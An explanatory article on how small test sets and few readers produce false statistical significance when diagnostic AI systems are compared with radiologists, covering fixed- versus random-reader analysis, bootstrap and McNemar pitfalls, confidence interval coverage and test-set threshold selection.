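# False significance from small test sets and few readers in comparisons of diagnostic AI with clinicians

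## What a comparison between AI and clinicians measures

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported that a neural network scored higher than the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on 420 chest X-rays, and that the difference was statistically significant. The paper said the network worked "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists".

In many studies of diagnostic AI, researchers give a system and a few clinicians the same images, score both against the known diagnoses, and test whether the gap between the scores is larger than chance would produce. To run the test, they must choose which parts of the study to assume would change if somebody repeated it, and papers often leave this choice unstated. The patients would certainly change. Whether the researchers assume the clinicians would change too determines what the result can support, and with only four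 or five clinicians it can determine whether the result is significant.

### The steps of a standalone comparison

A standalone comparison sets the AI system's output against the readings of clinicians who work without it. In a study of assisted reading, such as *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the same clinicians read with and without the system's help, to test whether it improves their readings. Most of radiology's statistical methods were developed to compare two ways of producing or viewing an image. The textbook chapter *Standalone CAD* (CAD is computer-aided detection) suggests that researchers rarely measured algorithms on their own partly because they had no accepted method.

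One of the studies in that chapter, a 2013 mammography experiment by Hupse and colleagues, follows the usual sequence. The researchers assembled 200 cases (a case is one patient's image or record). Eighty were positive cases, each with a single malignant mass, and 120 showed no disease. In such studies, the researchers must know the disease status of every case but keep it from the clinicians. Ideally they determine it from a biopsy, later follow-up or another source that doesn't depend on rereading the image.

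Nine radiologists then interpreted all 200 cases. Clinicians in this role are called readers. Each reader rated every case from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer and marked the most suspicious spot, and the algorithm did the same. The researchers then computed a figure of merit, the score under comparison, for each of the nine readers and for the algorithm. In this experiment, the figure of merit was the proportion of cancers correctly located at a set rate of false alarms. Finally, the researchers tested whether the readers' average score differed from the algorithm's by more than chance would explain.

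An algorithm run twice on the same images gives nearly the same output, so *Standalone CAD* treats the algorithm's score as fixed for a given set of cases, though a different set would give a different score. Different radiologists' readings of the same images vary much more than the algorithm's repeated outputs do.

The design remains in use. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) tested a mammography model against six radiologists at three levels of experience and reported a score of 52.94% for the model and 51.10% for the senior radiologists. It concluded that the model "matches senior radiologists", which is a claim about senior radiologists in general, although only a few took part.

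### Sensitivity, specificity, F1 and the ROC curve

Suppose a reader gives a yes-or-no answer on 200 cases, of which 50 are positive. The counts below are invented.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reader answers "yes" | 40 | 30 |
| Reader answers "no" | 10 | 120 |

Sensitivity is the probability of a "yes" when the disease is present, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Specificity is the probability of a "no" when the disease is absent, here 120 out of 150, also 0.80. The FDA, the US medical-device regulator, defines both terms this way in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that helps radiologists find abnormalities.

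F1, the score in the CheXNet comparison, combines sensitivity (under the name "recall") with precision, the fraction of "yes" answers that are right. Precision here is 40 out of 70, or 0.57. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

F1 leaves out the 120 correct "no" answers, so it depends heavily on how common the disease is in the test set. With ten times as many healthy patients and the same reader, false alarms would rise from 30 to 300 and F1 would fall to 0.21, while sensitivity and specificity stayed at 0.80. A comparison on shared cases is still fair in this respect, since the mix is the same for everyone, but comparing F1 scores from different test sets is of little use.

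Sensitivity and specificity depend partly on how readily a reader answers "yes". A reader who does so at the slightest doubt gains sensitivity and loses specificity without being any better at telling sick from healthy. This readiness also changes with circumstances. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, described mammography experiments called VIPER in which the proportion of cancers ranged from 11% to 50%. As cancers became more common, readers' average sensitivity rose and their average specificity fell, but their ability to tell cancer from non-cancer barely changed.

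The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows that underlying ability. If a reader or algorithm gives each case a graded rating, a researcher can place the cut-off for "yes" anywhere on the scale, and each cut-off gives a sensitivity and a specificity. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity across all the cut-offs. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains that an uninformative test produces a diagonal line, and that the better the test, the closer its curve comes to the top left corner.

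The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for perfect separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting as half. If three positive cases have ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and four negative cases have ratings of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve possible pairs. The positive case has the higher rating in ten of them, so the AUC is 0.83.

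Algorithms routinely produce graded ratings, but clinicians mostly do not. A clinician who answers only yes or no supplies a single point on the ROC plot, not a curve. The FDA guidance gives the example of asking readers for the clinical decision first and a rating immediately afterwards. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, object that rating scales force readers into an unnatural task. A radiologist reports a lung nodule as present or absent and does not score it out of 100.

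### What "statistically significant" refers to

A study measures its figure of merit once, on one set of cases, and repeating the study would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how large that difference typically is, in the same units as the score. For the invented reader above, whose sensitivity of 0.80 was measured on 50 positive cases, the standard error is about 0.06.

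A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on each side of the observed value. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, interpret the interval more practically as the range of values that the data cannot rule out at the 5% level.

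The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the AI and the clinicians truly performed equally well. It is not the probability that they perform equally well. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

Hillis and Schartz analyze data in which five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta, using two kinds of magnetic resonance image from the same 114 patients. The average AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897, a difference of 0.044, with a 95% interval from −0.00036 to 0.088 and a p-value of 0.0517. The interval just includes zero, which is equivalent to the p-value being just above 0.05. This does not show that the two kinds of image are equally good, because the interval also includes a difference of 0.08, which is large enough to matter to some clinicians.

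The type I error rate is how often a test gives a significant result when no difference exists. With a 5% threshold, the nominal rate is 5%. The actual rate matches it if the standard error accounts for everything that would vary if the study were repeated. If the standard error omits something, the confidence interval is too narrow, the p-value is too small, and false positives occur more than 5% of the time. No one can tell this from the published numbers.

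### Cases, readers and their interaction

Gallas, a statistician at the FDA, names three things that vary in a reader study, including the cases and the readers. Cases differ in difficulty, so a new sample of patients might by chance contain more obvious tumours and raise everyone's score. Readers differ in skill. *An overview of the field*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Standalone CAD*, puts the variability in mammography at up to 40% between radiologists who hold the certification that US law requires for the task. In the CheXNet study, the four radiologists' F1 scores ranged from 0.356 to 0.442, and the best of them scored slightly higher than the system, at 0.435.

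The remaining source of variation is the interaction between readers and cases. Readers find different cases hard, depending on their training and the patients they have seen before. Two radiologists might both have a sensitivity of 0.80 on the same 50 positive cases and each miss ten, with no patient missed by both. Which of them looks better in a study then depends on the kinds of patient the researchers happened to include.

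The FDA guidance also includes uncertainty about the true disease status, where applicable. This applies whenever the "known" status is the opinion of other experts, as it was for CheXNet.

### Two claims that sound alike

A significant result in a standalone comparison can mean either of two things:

- The system beat these four radiologists, and would beat them again on other cases like these.
- The system beats radiologists.

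To support the claim about the four readers, an analysis has to allow only for the choice of cases. This is called a fixed-reader analysis because the readers stay the same in every imagined repetition of the study. The broader claim is about readers who were not in the study, so its analysis has to allow for the choice of readers as well as cases. This is a random-reader analysis, where "random" means that the four readers count as a sample from a larger population, as 50 patients might be a sample of patients in general. When the cases count as a sample too, statisticians call it a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis. According to Gallas, its purpose is to describe an average performance that should carry over to the populations of readers and cases.

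An example shows why a claim about radiologists in general needs an analysis that accounts for differences between readers. Suppose that radiologists have an average sensitivity of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.06 between individuals, and that the system's sensitivity is also exactly 0.80. The average of four radiologists drawn at random will typically be about 0.03 above or below 0.80 (0.06 divided by the square root of four). If the four average 0.77, a large enough test set will show correctly that the system beats them, even though it is no better than radiologists in general. Adding cases makes the problem worse, if anything, because the p-value keeps shrinking while the error from the draw of readers stays the same.

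Treating readers as fixed or random can change which differences are statistically significant. In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, five observers graded the quality of scans processed by different software. The researchers chose a fixed-reader analysis because they had few observers, then ran a random-reader analysis for comparison, which gave wider intervals. Most findings on the low-dose scans remained significant, but on the full-dose scans the advantage of one deep-learning setting over the older method was no longer significant on two of the quality questions.

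Their reason for fixing the readers is common and, within limits, defensible. Hillis and Schartz recommend a fixed-reader analysis for studies with fewer than four readers, as a first step towards a conclusion. But a study with so few readers provides little information about readers in general, and a fixed-reader analysis supports conclusions only about the readers who took part, not about the profession.

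A study also needs fewer cases if its conclusion covers only its own readers. Hillis and Schartz calculate that a study with five readers and variability like that in the aorta study needs 213 cases for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05 if the conclusion is to cover other readers and other patients. If it is to cover only those five readers, 126 cases are enough.

The error can also overstate the evidence in favor of clinicians. Hupse and colleagues compared their nine radiologists with the algorithm using a test that allowed for variation between readers but treated the 200 cases as fixed. *Standalone CAD* applies the same test to a similar dataset, in which the radiologists located 71% of the cancers and the algorithm 59% when each raised false alarms on a fifth of the healthy cases. The p-value is 0.00015 with the cases held fixed. It rises to 0.04 when the analysis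 also allows for the choice of cases, which makes the evidence for the radiologists' advantage borderline.

Treating readers as a sample also assumes that they came from a particular population. No formula can make four academic radiologists from one university representative of the world's radiologists, so the FDA guidance asks for readers who represent the device's intended users. A random-reader analysis extends the conclusion to clinicians like those in the study, but someone still has to argue which clinicians those are. Hillis and Schartz ask authors to state which populations their conclusions cover and why they chose that analysis, and write that papers leave this out all too often.

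## How leaving out reader variation creates false significance

Researchers who compare an AI system with a panel of readers often get their standard error from a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by reusing the existing data. The analyst draws cases at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new set is as large as the original. Some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst scores the AI and the readers on this set, records the difference, and repeats the process. Hansson, Månsson and Båth (2021), in *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by comparison with gold standard ROC software*, used 2,000 repetitions as their standard setting. The middle 95% of the recorded differences form the confidence interval.

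An analysis that resamples only the cases is a fixed-reader analysis, because every repetition uses the same four readers. The size of the error from applying its result to readers in general can be found with a short calculation.

### The variance of the difference

A reader's true performance is, in effect, the score that the reader would get after reading a very large number of cases. Hillis, Al Mohammad and Brennan (2019), in *Estimating latent reader-performance variability using the Obuchowski-Rockette method*, define it this way to separate it from the score on a particular test set. Let R_j be the amount by which reader j's true performance exceeds the average for all readers in the population, and let σ_R² be the variance of these amounts. With J readers in the study, the observed difference D between the AI and the readers' average is

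D = Δ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_J)/J + e

Here Δ is the true difference between the AI and the average reader in the population, and e is the error from this particular set of cases. *Standalone CAD* uses the same model with the signs reversed, because it subtracts the algorithm's score from each radiologist's.

If the readers come independently from the population, their average has variance σ_R²/J. Writing V for the variance of e gives

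variance of D = V + σ_R²/J

A bootstrap over cases changes e from one repetition to the next but leaves every R_j where it was, so it estimates V alone.

Adding test cases does not reduce the omitted reader variance. Gallas splits the variance of a reader-averaged AUC into seven terms. Six have the number of diseased cases, healthy cases or both in the denominator, so doubling the test set halves or quarters them. The seventh is the reader variance divided by the number of readers, and it stays the same. *Assessment of Medical Imaging Systems and Computer Aids*, a tutorial review, gives a formula with the same property for planning a full study from a small pilot.

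Adding readers cannot reduce V to zero. The AI and the readers all assess the same patients, so part of the error in each reader's gap to the AI is common to the whole panel. Averaging over readers doesn't remove this shared-case covariance.

Leaving out reader variation affects standalone comparisons more than studies in which the same readers use two kinds of image. In those studies, a skilled reader tends to score well on both kinds, so the skill cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the model that Hillis and Schartz use, the only reader variation left is in how much each reader gains from one kind of image over the other. When readers are compared with an algorithm, their skill doesn't cancel, so all the variation in skill between readers stays in D.

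### The actual error rate of a nominal 5% test

Suppose the AI is exactly as good as the average reader in the population, so that Δ is zero and every significant result is a false positive. The analyst divides D by the case-only standard error, √V, and declares significance if the result is beyond ±1.96. Let r be the ratio of the missing variance to the variance that the analyst counted:

r = (σ_R²/J) / V

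The variance of D is then V(1 + r), and the analyst's test statistic has a standard deviation of √(1 + r) instead of 1. The chance that it lands beyond ±1.96 is

actual type I error rate = 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96/√(1 + r)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At r = 0 the formula returns 5%. It gives about 11% at r = 0.5, 17% at r = 1 and 26% at r = 2. The formula assumes that readers' true performances follow a normal distribution and that the bootstrap estimates V accurately, which it may not do in a small test set.

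In *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, Hillis (2023) describes the typical radiology reader study as having 4 to 10 readers and 25 to 100 diseased cases. A hypothetical study within that range has four readers and 75 diseased cases. Readers in the population have an average sensitivity of 80%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the AI's sensitivity is also 80%.

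A sensitivity of 80% measured on 75 cases has a standard error of 4.6 points. The five scores (the AI's and the four readers') tend to rise and fall together because they come from the same cases. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.4, then V is 4.6² × (1 − 0.4) × (1 + 1/4), which is 16, and the case-only standard error is 4 points. The reader part of the variance is 8²/4, also 16, so r is 1 and the test has a false-positive rate of 17%. Half of these false positives favor the AI, so an AI no better than the average reader is found significantly better than the panel in about one study in 12, compared with the nominal rate of one in 40.

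Suppose the four readers average 71% in one such study and the AI scores 80%. The case-only analysis gives a gap of 9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 16.8 and a p-value of 0.02. Including reader variation raises the standard error to 5.7 points, widens the interval to −2.1 to 20.1, and raises the p-value to 0.11. Even the second interval is too narrow for a real study, because it takes the 8-point standard deviation as known, whereas a researcher would have to estimate it from four readers.

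Changing the size of the study changes the error rate as follows.

| Readers | Positive cases | Case-only standard error (points) | Reader part of the standard error (points) | r | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 17% |
| 4 | 300 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4 | 38% |
| 4 | 750 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 10 | 55% |
| 16 | 75 (V held at 16) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 8% |

Quadrupling the number of cases more than doubles the error rate, because V shrinks while the reader part stays the same. As the test set grows without limit, the rate approaches 100%. With sixteen readers, the rate falls to about 8%. The last row holds V constant to isolate the effect of the reader part. In practice V would also fall slightly, to 13.6, and the rate would be nearer 8.5%.

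### Fixing the readers without mentioning it

Averaging readers' scores before testing treats the readers as fixed. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared AI models with four board-certified radiologists and four trainees. It averaged the scores within each group of four, then compared the groups and models with Friedman and Wilcoxon tests, which rank the competitors on the same cases. Because the four radiologists were averaged into a single competitor, no test run on the averages can show how much they differed from one another. Including that variation would widen the confidence interval, which could change a conclusion unless the gap between competitors is very large.

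Oakden-Rayner and Palmer write that researchers who average sensitivity and specificity across readers almost always calculate the confidence intervals from the number of cases, not the number of readers. They found that the 2018 study of CheXNeXt, the successor to CheXNet, resampled only cases in its bootstrap, and concluded that its standard errors were too small. They think the number of readers affects the uncertainty most when there are fewer than ten readers.

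With only two readers, the choice of reader can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* tested three AI models against two experts on dental X-rays and computed confidence intervals by resampling patients. The experts found 91.6% and 89.5% of the 438 abnormalities, and the best model found 83.1%. The first expert's lead over that model was statistically significant, but the second expert's was not. If the study had recruited only one of them, its conclusion would have depended on which one. The paper at least reports the two experts separately, so this dependence is visible.

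### Treating every reading as independent

Another shortcut is to pool all the readings in one table. If four readers each read 75 positive cases, the analyst has 300 human readings and tests them against the AI's answers as if they came from 300 separate patients. This leaves out both reader variation and the fact that the readers read the same cases.

McNemar's test is often used to compare yes-or-no answers on the same patients. It uses only the pairs in which one side is right and the other wrong, and it calculates the standard error from the number of those pairs, assuming they are independent. In the pooled version, the analyst pairs each reader's answer with the AI's answer on the same case, so with four readers the AI's single answer is counted four times. If the AI finds a cancer that all four readers miss, the analyst counts four pairs in the AI's favor, though they all come from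 one patient.

In the invented study, about 58 of the 300 pairs would have one side right and the other wrong. McNemar's test would therefore use a standard error of 2.5 points, although the true standard error is 5.7 points, and its error rate would be about 38%. Reader variation accounts for only part of this, because if all readers were equally skilled, the true standard error would be 4 points and the error rate still about 22%.

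Following the advice to recruit more readers makes the pooled test worse. With 16 readers instead of four, there are 1,200 pairs but still only 75 patients, and the error rate rises to about 55%.

A chi-square test on the pooled counts, with 75 answers from the AI and 300 from the readers, has a less predictable error rate. It treats the two groups as if they had read different patients, which makes the standard error too large. Hansson and colleagues simulated that mistake on its own, with one reader and 100 cases, and found that the error rate fell to 0.1%. In the invented study, that mistake nearly offsets the effect of leaving out reader variation, and the error rate is about 7%. With 300 positive cases instead of 75, it is 26%. An analyst can't tell from the test's output which of these situations applies.

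Corrected versions of McNemar's test account for related observations by grouping them. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers with those of relatives over several questions per pair. According to the paper, the ordinary test could underestimate the standard error because answers from one pair are related, so the analysis used a version that groups answers by pair. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used a similar extension and grouped the arbitrated cases by the two readers who had read them. This works because each such case belongs to one pair of readers. When every reader reads every case, grouping by patient still ignores variation among readers, and grouping by reader still treats different readers' results for the same case as independent. The analysis then has to account for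 both readers and cases.

### How much readers differ

The error rate depends on how large σ_R is. The best-known measurement comes from a 1996 study by Craig Beam and colleagues, in which 108 radiologists from a sample of 50 accredited US mammography centers interpreted the same 79 screening mammograms. Sensitivity varied by at least 40 percentage points between radiologists, and the rate at which they recommended a biopsy for women without cancer varied by at least 45. The area under the ROC curve varied by up to 11 points.

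The contrast between 40 points and 11 suggests that radiologists differ far more in how readily they call a patient back than in how well they tell cancer from healthy tissue. Sensitivity depends on both, so a test that treats readers as fixed tends to leave out more reader variance when it compares sensitivity than when it compares AUC. The same is true of F1, which also depends on the reader's cut-off.

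The 40-point range between the best and worst of 108 radiologists has to be converted to a standard deviation before it goes into the formula. A sample of that size from a normal distribution spans about five standard deviations, so the standard deviation would be about 8 points. But some of that spread is measurement error, because a radiologist may score low on 79 mammograms when several happen to be hard for that reader.

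Hillis and colleagues estimated this part using data from 29 radiologists in Jordan who each read 60 chest CT scans. The middle 95% of the observed AUCs covered a range of 0.18. After the researchers removed the measurement error, the estimated range of true AUCs was only 0.07. True differences between radiologists therefore made up about 15% of the observed variance. By the formula above, a fixed-reader test comparing an algorithm with four of these radiologists on those 60 scans would have an error rate between 5% and 6%, which is hardly a problem. With ten times as many scans, the rate would be roughly 10%.

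Other readers differ more, particularly in sensitivity. *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients using portable chest radiography* reports results for five readers who looked for collapsed lungs on the same X-rays. Their sensitivities on the first reading were 95%, 84%, 92%, 93% and 72%, a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. These percentages are consistent with 103 positive cases, which would add about 3 points of sampling error to each reader's score. Removing that error leaves a standard deviation of about 9 points.

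The five readers also read the same X-rays a second time, and the one who had scored 95% now scored 80%. The differences between readers that persisted across both readings correspond to a standard deviation of about 8 points, much of it due to one reader who came last both times. Five readers are too few to estimate the spread precisely, and the 95% interval for the first reading's standard deviation runs from about 6 to 28 points.

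Radiologists vary by a similar amount in routine screening. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists reading mammograms show wide variation*, Swedish researchers who analyzed 1.2 million mammograms found a mean sensitivity of 63% in the lowest quarter of radiologists and 84% in the highest. If sensitivity is normally distributed, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 8 points, which again includes some measurement error. The 8 points in the invented study are therefore realistic for sensitivity in mammography, though perhaps a little high, but would be far too high for the AUCs of the Jordanian radiologists.

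Figures from routine practice are harder to interpret than those from reader studies, because each radiologist sees different patients. *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms* reports false-positive rates from 2.6% to 15.9%. The range narrowed to between 3.5% and 7.9% after the researchers adjusted for differences in patients, radiologists and testing. The adjusted range probably understates how much radiologists differ, because the adjustment also removed some real differences between them.

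Chance can also produce a wide range of results among equally skilled readers. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, pairs of readers recalled between 1.4% and 7.9% of women, against 4.4% overall. Some pairs had read very few cases, with a minimum of 118. Over 118 cases, a pair with a true recall rate of 4.4% could easily record anything from 1% to 8%.

σ_R also depends on whom the researchers count as a reader. *Diagnostic Utility of Serial Radiography in Foot Osteomyelitis in People With Diabetes* found that radiologists outperformed other clinicians on patients' first X-rays. If researchers recruit from both groups and treat them all as "clinicians", the gap between the groups becomes part of the reader variation.

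### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists met this problem decades earlier, with words instead of readers. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies the argument to claims about GPT-4, describes a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964. An experimenter gives participants a language task using randomly chosen nouns and verbs, and finds a significantly higher result for nouns. Another experimenter picks different nouns and verbs and finds a significantly higher result for verbs. Both results may be true of the words used, and testing more participants would only make each experimenter more certain. In 1973, Clark called the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" because the experimenters had generalized to all nouns and verbs from an analysis that treated the few they tested as the only ones. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers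 (1999) wrote that the critique had profoundly changed how researchers analyze such data, but he thought they had overapplied it. As Schuurman (2011) summarizes his argument, carefully matching the words in the two conditions removes most of the bias. Radiologists do something similar when the same readers work with both kinds of image, but a standalone comparison has no readers on the AI's side to match.

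The psychologists also measured the error by simulation. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) applied the tests then in use to artificial experiments. One test treated the participants as a sample and the words as fixed, and another did the reverse. In extreme cases, these two gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. For a nominal 5% test, ten times the intended rate is a false positive in half of all experiments, which the formula above gives when r is about 7.4.

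Forster and Dickinson also checked a popular safeguard, running both tests and accepting a result only if both were significant. This did not reliably keep the error rate at its nominal level. The same applies to reader studies, where an analyst who gets significant results from one test with the readers fixed and another with the cases fixed still hasn't allowed for both sources of variation together.

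Analyses that account for variation among both readers and cases can keep the type I error rate at its nominal level. Three such methods did so in the simulations reported in *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs*, where each group of readers reads its own share of the cases. Their confidence intervals also had close to the intended coverage.

### When a fixed-reader test is the right one

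The 5% error rate of fixed-reader tests is correct for the narrower claim about the readers who took part, and for some decisions that claim is the useful one. If a hospital employs four radiologists and wants to know whether an AI system would find more pneumonias than they do, those four are the whole population of interest, so including reader variation would widen the hospital's confidence interval for no reason.

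Most published comparisons are written for a wider audience, for whom a significant fixed-reader result means less than it appears to. If the AI performs as well as the average radiologist, a large enough test set will still show a significant difference between the AI and the readers who took part, and the AI is equally likely to come out better or worse.

Having few readers doesn't justify using a fixed-reader standard error for a claim about other clinicians, because that means setting σ_R to zero. The pneumothorax data show that four or five readers give a poor estimate of σ_R, but even the lower end of its interval in those data was about 6 points.

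## What a few dozen positive cases can and cannot show

Even if every radiologist were equally skilled, the number of cases would limit the precision of a comparison, and positive cases are often a small part of the test set. CheXNet used a test set of 420 chest X-rays, but Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimate that only about 60 showed pneumonia.

### Precision comes from the positive cases

Healthy patients don't enter into sensitivity, so they add nothing to its precision. With a true sensitivity p and n positive cases,

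standard error of sensitivity = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If sensitivity is 80%, a test set with 60 positive cases gives a standard error of 5.2 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±10 points. With 30 positive cases, the interval is about ±14 points. Adding 10,000 healthy patients would make the specificity estimate very precise but would not change either sensitivity interval.

Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many positive cases. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculated the number of cases needed for programs that classify text, where the arithmetic is the same. At a true sensitivity of 80%, an interval of ±10 points requires about 60 positive cases, ±5 points about 243, and ±2.5 points nearly 1,000.

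### How much pairing helps

A difference between two sensitivities can be more precise than this suggests if the AI and the readers assess the same patients. To leave reader variation out of it, suppose there is only one radiologist, who finds 45 of 60 cancers (75%), while the AI finds 51 (85%). Let b be the number of cancers that only the AI finds and c the number that only the radiologist finds. Then

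difference = (b − c)/n

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Cancers that both find, or both miss, add nothing to b or c. The fewer the disagreements, the more precise the difference.

| Design | Only AI finds | Only radiologist finds | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 60 patients, 8 disagreements | 7 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.1 to 18.9 |
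| Same 60 patients, 14 disagreements | 10 | 4 | 6.1 | −2.0 to 22.0 |
| Two separate groups of 60 patients | – | – | 7.2 | −4.2 to 24.2 |

All three rows have the same two sensitivities, but only the first interval excludes zero. Readers can't check the result if a paper reports the sensitivities without the disagreements.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found the same pattern for language software. The more often two systems agree on the test items, the better the chance of detecting a given difference between them. But even a paired comparison needs many cases when the difference is tiny. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, estimated that at typical levels of agreement, it takes at least about 4,000 images to show that one imaging model is more accurate than another by one percentage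 point. The median test set has 500.

### A valid test keeps its 5% rate

A valid test at the 5% significance level has a type I error rate of 5% or less, even when the sample is small. The exact version of McNemar's test, for example, treats each disagreement between the AI and the radiologist as a coin toss, which is what it would be if the two were equally good. Eight tosses split 7 to 1 or more unevenly 7% of the time, so a 7-to-1 split in eight disagreements has a p-value of 0.07, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

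*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports p-values for a study of 21 children that had the same 7-to-1 split. The exact test gave 0.070. The usual version, which relies on a normal approximation, gave 0.034. A compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gave 0.039. The 60 cancers above would give the same p-values, because cases on which both sides agree don't affect the result.

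Fagerland and colleagues then calculated the type I error rate in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs. The rate never exceeded 3.7% for the exact test, 5% for the mid-p test, or 5.4% for the normal approximation. With 10 to 30 pairs, the exact test's rate averaged 0.9%, so the test was, if anything, far too conservative.

A small sample has low power, the probability of detecting a real difference. Averaged over a range of scenarios, the mid-p test needed 43 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference and 104 pairs for a 15-point difference. A study with 30 positive cases will therefore usually miss differences that would matter to patients. If studies of this size find false significant differences more than 5% of the time, something other than the sample size is the cause.

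### Intervals that cover too little

One possible cause is the way the confidence interval is calculated. The textbook method, often called the Wald or normal interval, estimates the standard error from the observed score, so an algorithm that scores high by luck also gets a narrow interval.

If the AI finds every cancer in the test set, the normal-approximation confidence interval for its sensitivity shrinks to a single point at 100%. With a true sensitivity of 95% and 20 positive cases, this happens 36% of the time. Bootstrapping gives the same interval, because resampling 20 correct answers always gives 20 correct answers.

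Coverage is how often an interval contains the true value, which should be 95%. The binomial distribution gives it exactly:

| Positive cases | Normal interval, true sensitivity 80% | Normal interval, 90% | Normal interval, 95% | Wilson interval, range over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 88% | 64% | 92–96% |
| 30 | 95% | 81% | 78% | 94–97% |
| 40 | 90% | 91% | 87% | 93–95% |
| 60 | 92% | 94% | 81% | 95–97% |

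The coverage is erratic as well as low, because one more or one fewer missed cancer can shift an interval enough to exclude the true value. At a sensitivity of 95%, a percentile bootstrap with many repetitions has exactly the same low coverage as the normal interval for 20, 30 and 40 positive cases, but its coverage reaches 95% with 60.

The Wilson interval in the last column avoids most of this by including only the true sensitivities for which the observed score would not be surprising. In effect, it adds about two hits and two misses to the data. In Anglin's example, a sensitivity of 0.88 measured on 30 positive cases has a normal interval of 0.76 to 1.00 and a Wilson interval of 0.72 to 0.96.

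F1 has no such simple formula, so researchers usually bootstrap its confidence interval. In Anglin's simulations, where 10% of the items were positive, the percentile bootstrap for F1 rarely reached even 90% coverage with 30 to 100 items in total, and it often fell short of 95% with 100 to 300. Adding one imaginary case to each of the four cells of the table before resampling brought coverage to 95% in almost all settings.

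Simulations based on real medical images are more reassuring about simple accuracy. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) applied 19 models to 12 classification tasks and found that percentile bootstrap intervals for accuracy reached about 94% coverage with around 50 cases. Balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally regardless of its size, needed about three times as many. With 50 test cases, every serious failure for accuracy came from a dataset in which some classes were much rarer than others, which is also true of a test set with few positives.

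This causes little false significance in a paired comparison. The normal interval for a difference uses a slightly smaller standard error than McNemar's test, which by a rough calculation raises the error rate from 5% to 5.7% with 60 positive cases and to 6.5% with 30. Both rates are well below the 17% that resulted from leaving out reader variation in the invented study.

Individual results can still be unreliable. Suppose the AI finds four cancers that the radiologist missed, the radiologist finds none that the AI missed, and they agree on the other 56. The AI is significantly better according to a percentile bootstrap, because fewer than 2.5% of the resampled sets leave out all four patients. Yet if the two were equally good at finding cancers, all four disagreements would favor the same one about one time in eight.

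### Choosing the threshold on the test set

If an algorithm's developers use the test set to choose the best threshold for calling a case positive, that threshold fits the quirks of those patients.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect with a questionnaire rather than an AI system, but choosing a cut-off works the same way for both. They pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies, of whom 10% had major depression, and treated them as the whole population. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sample sizes and picked the cut-off in each study that had the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

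In studies with 100 participants, about 10 of them positive cases, the "best" cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 on the same questionnaire. These studies overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 with 200 participants and 2.2 with 500. Specificity estimates stayed within one percentage point of the true value at every sample size. Fixing the cut-off in advance almost eliminated the bias, even in the smallest studies.

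Readers get no such adjustment, so in a standalone comparison the whole bias favors the AI. With 60 positive cases and 13 disagreements, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. A bias of 2.2 points would then raise the chance of a false win for the AI from 2.5% to about 5.6%.

### Testing many things and reporting the best

Many diagnostic systems look for several diseases, and researchers can score detection of each disease by sensitivity, specificity, F1 or AUC. If an AI is exactly as good as the readers on ten findings, and the ten tests are independent and use a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The chance of wrongly finding the AI better on at least one is 22%. Scores based on the same patients are usually correlated, which lowers these chances, but not to the 5% and 2.5% of a single test. The simplest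 correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so ten tests require a p-value below 0.005.

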